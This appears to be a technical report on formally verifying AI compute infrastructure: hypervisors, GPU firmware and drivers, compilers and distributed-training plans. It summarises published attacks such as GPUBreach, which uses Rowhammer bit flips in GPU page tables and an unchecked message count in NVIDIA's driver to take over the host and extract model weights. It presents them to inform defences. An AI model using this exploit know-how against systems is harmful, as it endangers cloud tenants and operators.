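The team wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that leaves out features such as traits (interfaces that several types can share) and dynamic dispatch (choosing which function to call while the program runs). They defined each μRust construct as a function in the logic of Isabelle/HOL. This technique, called shallow embedding, lets the proof assistant reason about the program as it would about any other mathematical function. An ordinary Rust compiler produces the code that runs on the server, so the proof is useful only if the compiler gives the program the same meaning as these definitions do. To check this, the team used Isabelle/HOL to generate runnable code from the specifications and tested the engine against it. This is weaker than the check of seL4's binary because tests cover only some inputs.

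Each function has a contract in separation logic, which is designed for programs that work directly with memory. Its central operator, written ∗, joins two statements about separate parts of memory. "P ∗ Q" means that the memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and Q true of the other. The benefit comes from the frame rule:

if {P} code {Q}, then {P ∗ R} code {Q ∗ R}.

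Here {P} code {Q} means that if the code starts in a state where P holds, it ends in one where Q holds. If a function changes one table entry, its contract only needs to describe that entry. The rule guarantees that any statement R about the rest of memory remains true. Without it, the team would have to prove again for every function that it leaves all other customers' tables unchanged.

Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends the engine a request to be turned on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and change nothing else. The formal text is long even for this simple case, because it must record the result of every check the engine has made by that point.

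To prove a contract, the team computes the weakest precondition of each piece of code, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the code to work. For the expression x + y with 8-bit unsigned numbers, the precondition is x + y ≤ 255, so that the sum fits into the variable that stores it. If the contract guarantees that x and y are at most 100, the sum is at most 200 and the proof succeeds. If the contract allows x to be 200, the proof fails and the engineer has found an overflow. The team proves total correctness, so it must also show that every function terminates. This is essential beneath a cloud hypervisor because a hypercall that never returned could tie up a processor core permanently.

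The contracts describe individual functions, but confidentiality is a property of the whole system. To prove it, the team wrote a more abstract model in which each hypercall is a single step, and used refinement to connect the model to the contracts. The confidentiality theorem is noninterference for this model, with an exception for permitted information flows.

In their summary of a 2026 conference talk on the engine, Becker, Chong and colleagues describe an expansive observer who monitors the system's actions. They separately prove integrity, meaning that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of any other. Integrity is easier to state than confidentiality because it concerns a single run of the system.

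The model treats each hypercall as one step, which is a simplification because Graviton5, the Amazon processor on which the engine runs, has 192 cores, and several can make hypercalls at once. The model is accurate only if the engine's locks make each call appear to happen in a single step. The team's proofs about the locks use Iris and Verus, which don't share a logic with Isabelle/HOL, so someone has to check that the properties proved about the locks match those the Isabelle/HOL proof assumes. Amazon Science has promised a later account of how the team reasons about concurrent code.

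### Reading Amazon's claims

The model and proof have grown from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in June 2026. Much of this is specification, which defines the processor, the Rust code and the properties to prove. A human reviewer still has to read the specifications but can leave the proof steps to Isabelle/HOL. *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the prover could check the quarter-million-line version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop.

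So far that reader has mostly been Amazon. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a white paper on the engine and a review by the security firm NCC Group under the heading of independent validation. But Amazon published the white paper itself, and NCC Group did its review in 2023, three years before the engine launched. Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would be a real check. Amazon has already released AutoCorrode, the library of proof tools behind the work, so outsiders can examine the method.

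Amazon's descriptions of what the proof covers have become narrower. In December 2025, Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". At the launch in June 2026, Saidi limited the claim to the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Becker and colleagues also include guest power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of aborts, which are exceptions raised when a memory access fails. They list PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller as remaining work. On its product page for one group of machines, AWS nevertheless promises "mathematical certainty" that customers are isolated from one another and from AWS staff, which is a broader claim than the published scope supports.

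The parts the proof leaves out matter because they belong to the same privileged component as the parts it covers. A faulty unproved hypercall could write a wrong entry into a table that the proved hypercalls rely on. Rust and Amazon's tests make this less likely, but they already did so before the proof existed. The gap matters for AI because servers usually connect to their accelerators through PCI Express, so assigning a GPU to a virtual machine requires PCI device management, which the proof does not yet cover.

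### Which machines use the engine

The engine became available with the M9g and M9gd machines on 10 June 2026 (AWS, *Now available*, 2026). AWS has since added it to the memory-optimized R9g and R9gd and also names the C9g. Saidi says it runs on all Graviton5 machines, which would include the six further types that Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports from Amazon's conference in December 2026, two of which started as previews. All of these are general-purpose computers without GPUs.

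Amazon's newest GPU machines, the P7 UltraServers, use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which pairs the GPUs with NVIDIA's own Vera processor instead of Graviton5. Buck (2026) announced them on 1 December 2026 in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*. The case of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, is less clear because AWS describes Graviton as the host processor in Trainium systems but doesn't specify the generation. If it is Graviton5, Saidi's statement might apply, though the proof would still lack the part about PCI devices. Wilson's slides present AI inference as protected by the Nitro System, but that is the name for Amazon's whole platform, most of which has no proof. Anyone renting a GPU or Trainium machine should assume that the engine is absent unless Amazon confirms otherwise in writing.

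The engine is already useful for AI agents, however. Buck notes that agentic systems depend on ordinary processors to host sandboxes and run tools and code. An operator can keep the model on GPU machines and give each agent a small Graviton5 machine for its commands. The smallest R9g has one virtual processor and 8 GiB of memory. If an agent took over the Linux kernel on its machine, the engine would still separate it from other machines on the same chip. A single Graviton5 chip could in principle host up to 192 machines of this size, so that separation matters a great deal. The largest size takes all 192 cores and has no neighbours, so the engine's remaining benefit there is to keep Amazon's own hypervisor out of the customer's memory.

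Amazon's launch figures don't show how much the engine slows workloads. R9g machines offer up to 25% more computing performance than their predecessors, but they have a new processor, a cache five times as large and faster memory. A fair test would run the same workload on the same chip with and without the engine, which customers can't do because the engine is always on.

### SeKVM and a small core under Linux

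Operators who run their own machines can't install Amazon's engine, but researchers at Columbia University have shown how to give Linux a similar core. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li et al., 2021) describes their system, SeKVM, which splits KVM into KCore and KServ. KCore has about 3,800 lines of code and runs at Arm's hypervisor privilege level, while KServ contains the rest of KVM and Linux. Because KCore controls the second-stage tables and the IOMMU, KServ keeps the drivers and the scheduler but can no longer read a guest's memory.

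The design resembles Amazon's. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* describes the Nitro Hypervisor as based on core KVM technology, so in both designs a small component restricts a much larger one that descends from KVM. The Columbia team proved in Rocq (then called Coq) that KCore matches its specification and that the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data hold even if an attacker controls KServ. Guests have to encrypt their own disk and network traffic, because it passes through KServ. The original proof also assumed that changes to memory become visible to all processor cores in the same order, which is not true of Arm chips. The group later removed this assumption.

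Unlike Amazon's launch figures, the SeKVM benchmarks include a comparison with the same system without the verified core. Li and colleagues ran applications such as the Apache web server and the Redis database in virtual machines on Arm servers, and most ran less than 10% slower on SeKVM than on unmodified KVM. The slowdown comes partly from the extra switches into KCore and partly from the second address translation that now applies to Linux itself. None of the benchmarks used an accelerator. A training job that spends nearly all its time on the GPU and rarely calls the hypervisor should slow down less, but this would have to be measured.

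The main disadvantage is maintenance. Linux has a new release every two or three months. SeKVM's developers have verified versions of KCore for several releases of KVM, and KCore changes much less than the code around it, but an operator would still need someone who can repair the Rocq proofs whenever it does change. SeKVM is also a research prototype for Arm, and porting it to x86-64 would require a new hardware model and new proofs about the page tables.

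### Atmosphere and automated proofs

Atmosphere is an attempt to make microkernels like seL4 easier to verify. Chen, Li and colleagues presented it at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference, in *Atmosphere: Practical Verified Kernels with Rust and Verus* (2025). They wrote the kernel in Rust and verified it with Verus, which relies on an SMT solver. The kernel needed about three lines of proof per line of code, against nearly 30 for seL4. The comparison slightly overstates Atmosphere's advantage, because the seL4 figure includes more levels of refinement and the proof of seL4's C code doesn't require trusting an SMT solver.

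Atmosphere runs on multicore x86-64 machines, although a single lock lets only one core into the kernel at a time. This keeps the proof close to the single-core case, but programs that make frequent kernel calls will have to wait for the lock. In the Atmosphere paper's measurements, a call and reply between two programs took about as long as on seL4, and network and disk drivers running as ordinary programs performed nearly as well as fast unverified libraries for the same hardware.

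Atmosphere has the same problem as seL4 on a GPU host, since no vendor supplies a driver for it, and it lacks seL4's years of use in products. It matters more for later projects, because if a small team can verify a new kernel with tools that resemble ordinary programming, an operator might eventually commission one for a special purpose.

| | Proof tools | Processors | Use so far | Measured speed |
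|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle/HOL; SMT solvers for the binary | Arm, RISC-V, x86-64 | Embedded products | Messages nearly as fast as in the best unverified kernels of its family |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Isabelle/HOL; Iris and Verus for locks | Graviton5 | Commercial cloud | Launch figures combine it with a new chip |
| SeKVM | Rocq | Arm | Research prototype | Under 10% slower than KVM for most applications tested |
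| Atmosphere | Verus | x86-64 | Research prototype | Call and reply about as fast as on seL4 |

### Renting, retrofitting or building

Renting is the right choice for most operators whose work fits on Graviton5 machines, especially for running agents' commands. It requires no proof engineers, and Amazon maintains the proofs as the code changes. But the customer has to trust Amazon that the engine on the server is the one it verified, because the attestation that Wilson describes identifies the software inside the customer's own virtual machine, not the engine. A customer can reasonably ask for the white paper's list of assumptions, a current list of the hypercalls that the proof covers, and a date for third-party access to the code.

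Retrofitting a core suits an organisation that owns its servers, must keep Linux for its GPU drivers and fears that customers or agents will attack one another through the hypervisor. At present it would have to turn a research prototype into a product and, for x86-64, redo much of the proof. Only a large cloud provider or AI developer is likely to find this worthwhile. Such a company could write its core in restricted Rust and start from AutoCorrode. The first version of the specification should cover the IOMMU and device assignment, because a core that leaves them for later has the same gap as Amazon's engine.

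A microkernel suits machines where the operator can do without Linux or confine it to an untrusted guest. Candidates include the gateway for outgoing data and a machine that holds the keys to encrypted weights, since both have few devices and change rarely. For a general AI host, operators who want to run existing programs without Linux may prefer Asterinas, a Rust kernel that offers Linux's interface but relies mainly on memory safety instead of a full proof.

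## Securing accelerator firmware and GPU drivers

A hypervisor can decide which virtual machine gets a GPU, but it doesn't control what happens inside the GPU. Small processors on the chip run the vendor's firmware, and a large driver on the host exchanges messages with them. NVIDIA has formally verified parts of its firmware, but no GPU maker has published a proof of its driver. In 2026, researchers showed that a GPU program could take over the host through flaws in NVIDIA's driver.

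### The processors that manage a GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU. The H100's Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks other firmware. The GPU System Processor, or GSP, initializes the chip and manages its resources. A third processor, SEC2, produces attestation reports and receives protected data. All three use RISC-V, an open instruction set.

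Secure boot starts with permanent code on the chip, which checks the signature on the Foundation Security Processor's firmware. NVIDIA bundles the GSP's firmware with the host driver, so it starts in ordinary host memory, where an attacker could alter it. The Foundation Security Processor therefore copies the first part of the GSP's firmware, checks NVIDIA's signature and only then lets it run. That part loads and checks the rest.

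When the GPU runs in its confidential-computing mode, the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, with different keys for different channels and directions. A hardware firewall hides the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error code. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do.

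For attestation, NVIDIA burns a unique key into each chip during manufacture. The chip uses this key to certify a second key, which signs a report of 64 records, each containing a hash of some firmware or configuration. The user's software compares the records with reference values from NVIDIA.

Everything above these processors has to trust them, because they hold the keys and set up the memory protection before any other software can check them. But a signature only shows that NVIDIA released the firmware. Firmware with a buffer overflow will still pass secure boot and attestation. Outsiders can't easily look for such bugs because the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of its behavior from intercepted messages and patents, and they found that NVIDIA's own accounts were inconsistent about which processor performs attestation.

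### Why the host driver is hard to prove

The GPU driver runs in the host's operating-system kernel with full privileges. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), its main tasks are allocating GPU memory, submitting commands and building the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each GPU program can reach. The separation between users sharing a GPU therefore depends on the driver as well as the hardware.

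Size is the obvious obstacle to verifying a GPU driver. AMD's Linux driver is over 700 times as long as the version of seL4 that Murray and colleagues proved secure. The driver's kernel privileges make this worse, because a stray write anywhere in the driver can corrupt any verified part. Engineers would first have to separate the critical code from the rest, as Amazon did with its hypervisor.

Verifying the driver also requires a specification of the device it controls. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that NVIDIA's driver can send to the GSP. A full proof would need a contract for each one, and only NVIDIA can compare those contracts with the firmware's source code. Linux developers are writing newer GPU drivers in Rust, which prevents many memory errors without a proof, but most clusters will depend on the existing C drivers for years.

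### NVIDIA's move from C to SPARK

Firmware is a more promising target because its programs are smaller and NVIDIA controls both the code and the chip. Most of the published detail about NVIDIA's proofs comes from a case study by AdaCore, which sells the tools for SPARK. AdaCore quotes NVIDIA engineers by name, but it is unlikely to dwell on failures involving its own product.

AdaCore's *NVIDIA* describes a trial in the last quarter of 2018 in which a small team rewrote nearly all of two existing C programs in SPARK within three months. One program was the root of trust for code on several other security processors, and the other resized protected memory regions under a real-time operating system. The team concluded that better security and more efficient verification offset the cost of training and new tools. AdaCore gives no defect counts or working hours for either version, so readers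 can't check that conclusion.

Cameron Buschardt, an NVIDIA engineer, compared his SPARK modules with equivalent C modules and found almost identical machine code and no difference in performance. This is plausible because a program that provably stays within its buffers doesn't need to check each access while it runs. James Xu, who manages GPU software security, had expected development to take twice as long as in C. He called the actual delay "a minor annoyance", provided that teams chose small, isolated components. Buschardt described his first attempts to prove harder algorithms as "disastrous", though he later became an advocate. NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of the trial and more than 50 by the second quarter of 2022.

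For most components, NVIDIA proves only the absence of runtime errors, such as out-of-bounds accesses and integer overflows. For the copy function, this would mean proving that every write stays inside the buffer, so a version that copied the bytes in reverse order would also pass. Xu estimated that about 70% of common published vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. The remainder includes logic errors, such as a boot program accepting the wrong signing key without crashing.

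NVIDIA goes further for its root-of-trust programs and critical parts of an embedded operating system, proving that the code conforms to a specification. Neither kind of proof covers C code called from SPARK. In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Marko Mitic of NVIDIA explains that SPARK proves the preconditions of such a call, but engineers have to test what the C code does.

AdaCore doesn't list the products that contain proved code. A 20-engineer NVIDIA team uses SPARK for secure boot, firmware updates, device recovery and attestation on GPUs, and other SPARK code authenticates the GPU's firmware image. Data-center GPUs need all of these functions. But the trial involved a real-time program, and a safety assessor reviewed the results, which suggests that the proved code is more likely to be in cars and other embedded products, whose manufacturers must satisfy safety standards.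 A proof for a car's computer supports a claim about a data-center GPU only if both run the same code in the same configuration.

### The separation kernel on the control cores

According to AdaCore, each NVIDIA chipset contains 10 to 40 RISC-V control cores, and NVIDIA had shipped more than a billion of these cores by 2024. NVIDIA built its own separation kernel for them. A separation kernel can isolate firmware programs from one another, so a flaw in one does not necessarily expose another's keys.

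Adam Zabrocki and Mitic presented the design at Black Hat 2025 and DEF CON 33. The kernel works alongside hardware protections, including one that limits which memory other parts of the chip can access and one that prevents attackers from diverting a program's control flow.

Accounts differ on how much of the kernel NVIDIA has formally verified. An online summary of the Black Hat talk *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* describes the whole kernel as formally verified. AdaCore's case study, which is about three years older and probably concerns the same kernel, mentions only "formally verified components". NVIDIA may have verified the rest since then, but buyers should assume the narrower claim until NVIDIA confirms the broader one. Neither account mentions a proof of noninterference between the firmware programs.

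### A red team that ended up attacking RISC-V

NVIDIA's red team had earlier tried to break firmware written in SPARK. Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov presented the exercise at DEF CON 29 in 2021, and *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) summarises it. The team assessed the language from an attacker's point of view, then decompiled the firmware's binary to see what the processor would execute. This work led the team to a flaw in the RISC-V instruction set.

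The flaw involved a register that holds the address the processor jumps to after an error. The RISC-V manual didn't define the register's value at start-up, so an error before the firmware set it could send the processor to an unintended address. The team exploited this by glitching the chip, which means physically disturbing it to make it malfunction. No proof about the SPARK source would have caught the problem, because such a proof assumes the processor executes the program correctly from its first instruction.

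Moy, who works for AdaCore, argues that the team turned to the hardware because SPARK had protected the software. That is a reasonable interpretation, but one exercise can't rule out exploitable logic errors in the firmware. Moy also notes that SPARK's prover doesn't detect memory exhaustion or check timing requirements.

### Intel's proofs about existing C firmware

NVIDIA rewrote its code so that it could be verified. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) reports that Intel has instead tried to verify the existing C code of its TDX Module, firmware that runs on Intel's server processors and isolates virtual machines from the hypervisor. Like GPU firmware, the module handles hardware registers and requests from software it can't trust.

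Intel and researchers in Munich and Taiwan selected 22 of the module's interface functions and derived 418 verification tasks from the unmodified code. They replaced hardware operations with a model that allows more behavior than the real hardware, and refined it only when it caused a false alarm. They then ran six automatic tools, including the bounded model checkers CBMC and ESBMC. Between them, the tools solved 59% of the tasks, leaving about 170 unsolved.

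Many of the failures had more to do with how firmware is written than with difficult logic. Firmware often interprets the same bytes in several ways, specifies the exact layout of data in memory and reimplements standard functions in assembly code. Some tools couldn't parse this code and, worse, others silently gave wrong results. Intel published the tasks, and several of the tools' developers are now fixing the problems. Intel also released HarnessForge, a program that extracts the code relevant to each task, reducing the code's size by 60% on average. GPU firmware and drivers in C probably contain similar code, so vendors could use Intel's tasks to test a tool before relying on it.

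Even if each function is correct, the hypervisor has to call them in the right order. To set up a protected virtual machine, it must create the machine, configure an encryption key, add memory pages several times and then initialise the machine. A second group, with researchers at Princeton, first proved a contract {P} f {Q} for each function f. It then replaced the body of f with an arbitrary change of state that satisfies the postcondition Q. The model checker can then check, without examining the code of f, that the precondition of the next function g holds in every state f could leave behind. The group verified all eight sequences it chose, which use 25 different functions. Without the contracts, checking each sequence exceeded a two-hour time limit. Intel is still extending the method to code that runs on several cores at once.

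### How GPUBreach got past the IOMMU

GPUBreach is a useful test of this work because it broke two assumptions that a proof might easily have relied on. It uses Rowhammer, an effect in which reading some rows of a memory chip very rapidly flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer*, by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, had already demonstrated such flips in GPU memory. GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables.

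Each entry in a page table contains the number of a physical page. The attacker arranges GPU memory so that a flipped bit makes one of the attacker's own entries point to a page that holds part of the attacker's page table. The attacker's GPU program can then edit the table and reach all of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues used this access in tests to extract language-model weights. They also changed one branch instruction in a numerical library, which cut the accuracy of five image models from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

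Page-table entries can also refer to host memory. The IOMMU was on, so the GPU could reach only the buffers that the driver shares with it. One of these buffers holds messages from the GSP, each with a count of the entries it occupies. The driver copies that many entries into a private 16-entry buffer without checking the count. This is the copy function again, with m = 16 and n under the attacker's control. By supplying a larger count, the researchers overwrote the driver's private data and eventually gained full control of the host.

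The first assumption to fail was that memory keeps the values software writes to it. Even if the driver wrote a correct page table, a proof of its code couldn't have prevented a bit from flipping afterwards. The second assumption was that only trusted parts of the GPU write to the shared buffers. A proof of the GSP's firmware wouldn't have helped, because the attacker replaced the message after the GSP had written it.

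A proof of the driver could have helped, but only if it assumed that the GPU could send any value. The proof would then have required a check that the count is at most 16. If the engineers had specified that the GPU never sends a larger count, the proof would have succeeded and the flaw would have remained. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. Some of these places contain assertions, but only in debug builds.

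### What the IOMMU and error correction still do

The IOMMU worked as intended in this attack by keeping the GPU out of the rest of the host's memory, but it doesn't control what the driver does with data from the buffers it lets the GPU access. It can still stop simpler attacks. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the researchers behind another GPU attack recommend turning it on. It can't protect users of the same GPU from one another, because their data never has to leave the GPU's memory.

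Lin and colleagues demonstrated the full attack only on the RTX A6000, a workstation card that clouds also rent out, with error-correcting memory (ECC) turned off. Two cloud providers they checked offered such cards with ECC off by default. ECC takes up about 6% of the card's memory and slows it by up to 10%. Larger server GPUs use a different type of memory, HBM, and the researchers knew of no Rowhammer attack on those GPUs. But the flaws in the host driver don't depend on the GPU model. The researchers confirmed them on an L4 server card by simulating the bit flips, and also confirmed them across driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

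ECC is a weaker defence than it first seemed. *GPUThor* (2026) uses more intense access patterns to cause far more bit flips than earlier attacks. The ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three can make it change the data to another wrong value. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that when one memory bank was hammered for a day with ECC on, the card detected 11 errors it couldn't correct and missed one, which silently corrupted data. Each uncorrectable error that ECC detects stops every program on the GPU, so ECC still slows an attacker and makes the attack conspicuous. Operators should keep it on and watch its error counters.

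### What to prove, what to isolate and what to ask

Vendors can already prove that small firmware programs have no runtime errors, and that a few critical ones, such as boot checks, meet a specification. The driver code that receives messages from the GPU would be a sensible next target. A vendor could put this code in a small module that copies each message to private memory, checks every length and index, and then passes the message on. Copying first prevents a compromised GPU from changing a value after the check. Verifying this module would take far less work than verifying the whole driver. Lin and colleagues recommend copying and checking the messages even without a proof.

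For now, operators can only isolate the rest of the driver. They can run it in a virtual machine, give that machine a whole GPU and use the IOMMU to restrict the GPU to the virtual machine's memory. An attacker who repeats GPUBreach there should gain control of the virtual machine but not of the host. In a container, the same attack would compromise the kernel that all containers on the host share. This isolation depends on the hypervisor configuring the IOMMU correctly, and neither Amazon's proof nor the x86-64 proof of seL4 covers that configuration. Customers who don't trust one another also shouldn't share a GPU with GDDR6 memory, because these attacks work on that type of memory.

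Buyers can ask the vendor for information that NVIDIA's public accounts leave out:

- Which firmware components on this exact GPU model have proofs, and in which firmware versions?
- Does each proof cover only runtime errors or also a specification, and can the buyer read that specification?
- How much C and assembly code runs in the same protection domain as the proved code?
- Does the driver treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted, and which version fixed the flaws that GPUBreach used?
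- What do the registers that remain readable through the firewall do?

The question about driver versions is the most urgent. When Lin and colleagues reported the GPUThor attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. In August 2026, OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, pointed its members to new NVIDIA guidance on GPUThor and noted that the attack had no CVE number, the identifier that many operators use to track fixes. An operator who only watches for CVEs could therefore miss the problem. If a cloud provider runs the driver on a shared host, its customers should ask the provider about the driver version and whether ECC is on.

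## Checking compilers and GPU programs

Compilers sometimes translate correct source code wrongly, so a proof about the source may not hold for the compiled program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, that miscompiled a function testing whether 1 is greater than 255. The compiled function returned true. Suppose a program uses such a comparison to check that a buffer is larger than the message being copied into it. With a 1-byte buffer and a 255-byte message, the compiled check would pass and the copy would overrun the buffer, even if the source code had a valid proof. Every compiler, including those inside WebAssembly sandboxes, therefore belongs to the trusted computing base of the programs it translates.

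### Proving the compiler or checking its output

One remedy is to prove the compiler itself correct. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. Its proof, written in Rocq, shows that

execution(binary, s, e) ⊆ execution(source, s, e)

for every program that CompCert accepts and whose behavior the C standard defines. Refinements combine, so if the source code also refines a specification, the binary does too.

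The condition about defined behavior matters in practice because a compiler may do anything with a program that triggers undefined behavior. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds, such as overflowing a signed integer. Yang and colleagues describe a case in Native Client, Google's sandbox for untrusted code. A routine source change introduced the expression 1<<32, which is undefined for 32-bit integers, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. CompCert's theorem would not have ruled this out, but a proof that the source has no runtime errors would have. A verified compiler is therefore most valuable for code that already has such a proof.

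CakeML is a verified compiler for a dialect of the functional language ML. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, so their proof also covers the compiler's binary. CompCert's proof doesn't cover the CompCert binary, because an ordinary OCaml compiler produces it. But AI clusters contain almost no code written in the ML language, so CakeML is mainly an option for small new tools.

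The alternative to proving a compiler correct is translation validation, which checks each binary against its source after the build, as Sewell, Myreen and Klein did for seL4. But the checking tool sometimes can't prove a correct translation correct, and someone then has to rewrite the source or leave that code unverified. Alive2 applies the method to individual optimizations in LLVM, which many machine-learning compilers use to generate machine code, but it checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. CompCert combines the two approaches. Unproved code assigns variables to processor registers, and a proved checker then examines the assignment.

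### Random tests of CompCert, GCC and LLVM

Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared the binaries' output. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program, and 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even with optimization turned off.

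The team also found six bugs in CompCert that led to wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Another problem came from the specification, because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor did not limit a number to the 16 bits available in the instruction. The assembler rejected the resulting code, so no faulty binary came out. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. The team spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, and the version then under development was the only compiler in the study for which they found no wrong code. They found bugs in every other compiler's optimizer but none in CompCert's.

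This is strong evidence for proving compilers correct, but Csmith did not generate floating-point code, so the tests don't cover the arithmetic that AI models mostly use. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) reported more than 220 further bugs in ordinary compilers (GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler).

In measurements Leroy published in 2009, CompCert's output ran about 7% slower on a PowerPC processor than GCC's output at the first optimization level and 12% slower than at the second. The gap is probably wider for numerical code on current processors, because CompCert doesn't rewrite loops to process several numbers with one instruction. CompCert also compiles only C, which excludes most of a serving stack. It would suit a small C program like the gateway for outgoing data, where the network usually limits the speed.

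### Rewrite rules in XLA

Machine-learning compilers such as XLA, TVM and Triton turn operations on tensors into code for accelerators. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes; a list has one and a matrix has two. Researchers have proved individual steps of the translation correct, but nobody has proved any of these compilers correct as a whole. Their developers change them constantly, and on NVIDIA GPUs a proprietary assembler performs the last step.

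XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 rules, each of which replaces part of a computation with a cheaper equivalent. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, show why testing such a rule on small cases can mislead. One possible rule claims that the following two procedures give the same result:

- Take the first half of the tensor along each axis, then set every element to zero whose index is at least 1 on all axes.
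- Take every second element along each axis, then set the same positions to zero.

The rule holds for one axis but fails for two or more. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, both procedures give 1, 0. For a 4 × 4 matrix with the numbers 1 to 16 in reading order, the first procedure gives the rows (1, 2) and (5, 0), while the second gives (1, 3) and (9, 0).

TensorRight proves rules for any number of axes and any size. This is possible because a counterexample with many axes can usually be shrunk to one with fewer. Each condition in a rule, and each pair of places where the rule reads the same tensor, can force the counterexample to keep at most one axis. If a rule reads a tensor in n places and has m conditions, checking it with up to n(n − 1)/2 + m axes is therefore enough. For example, a rule with one read and two conditions needs checking only for one and two axes, because an axis could be removed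 from any counterexample with three. An SMT solver checks these cases for axes of any length.

Arora and colleagues used TensorRight to prove 115 of the 175 rules, 108 of them in under a second each. The proofs can also improve the compiler. XLA's developers had restricted a padding rule, commenting in the code that "we cowardly refuse to think about it" in the general case, but TensorRight proved a general version.

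These proofs apply to rules that someone has restated in TensorRight's own language, so XLA's C++ version of a rule could still contain a mistake. TensorRight can't express the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory. It also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers and doesn't cover the later steps that generate machine code.

### Checking how training is split across GPUs

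Before a large training run, software divides the model's computation among thousands of GPUs. Suppose one step has to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. One GPU adds 1 and 2 to get 3, another adds 3 and 4 to get 7, and a communication step called all-reduce gives both GPUs the total of 10. If the software omits the all-reduce, the GPUs continue with 3 and 7. The run doesn't crash, but the model trains on wrong values. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs in how three training systems split up work. Developers and users discussed one of them, a scaling error in Megatron-LM, for months before they located it.

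TrainVerify compares the plan with a description of the same model for a single device, and tries to prove that the two give the same output for every input. It divides both computations into stages and checks that each stage gives matching outputs when its inputs match. It also replaces huge tensors with small ones that have the same structure, relying on a proof that the result carries over to the full size. The checks ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory.

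| Model | Parameters | GPUs in the plan | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

Nine hours is a small delay for a training run that takes weeks. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for the smallest Llama model, and TrainVerify caught each one within a minute. It also found new errors in nnScaler, the training framework it works with. In one, a plan split a text between GPUs but restarted the position numbers for each part.

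The proof covers only the plan, not faults during execution in memory buffers, the communication library or the GPU programs. The single-device description also comes from nnScaler, so an error that affects both versions in the same way could go unnoticed. TrainVerify needs a graph of the whole computation. Megatron-LM doesn't provide one, so an operator using it would have to extract the graph and record how each piece of a tensor relates to the whole tensor.

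The engine that serves a model often uses a different implementation from the framework that trained it. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents a method that checks whether the two are equivalent and searches for the necessary rewrite rules during the check.

### Races and bad accesses in GPU programs

Each operation in a plan runs as one or more GPU programs, in which thousands of threads execute the same code on different data. Such a program should be memory-safe, have no data races, and compute the same function as a reference, which is usually a few lines of PyTorch. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location without synchronization and at least one of them writes to it.

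*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026) describes a race in an AI-optimized program that copies entries from a cache and then clears them. If two positions in a text refer to the same entry, two groups of threads work on it at once. One group may clear the entry before the other has read it, and the second group then copies zeros, which makes the gradient wrong. Every access stays within bounds, and NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which monitors programs while they run, doesn't detect this kind of race.

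Another program in the paper reads eight numbers at a time from a tensor that may hold only one. When it holds one, the other seven come from neighbouring data, and most tools do not detect the error if that data is in the same larger block of memory as the tensor. The copy function in the first section would have the same fault if its source held fewer than n bytes.

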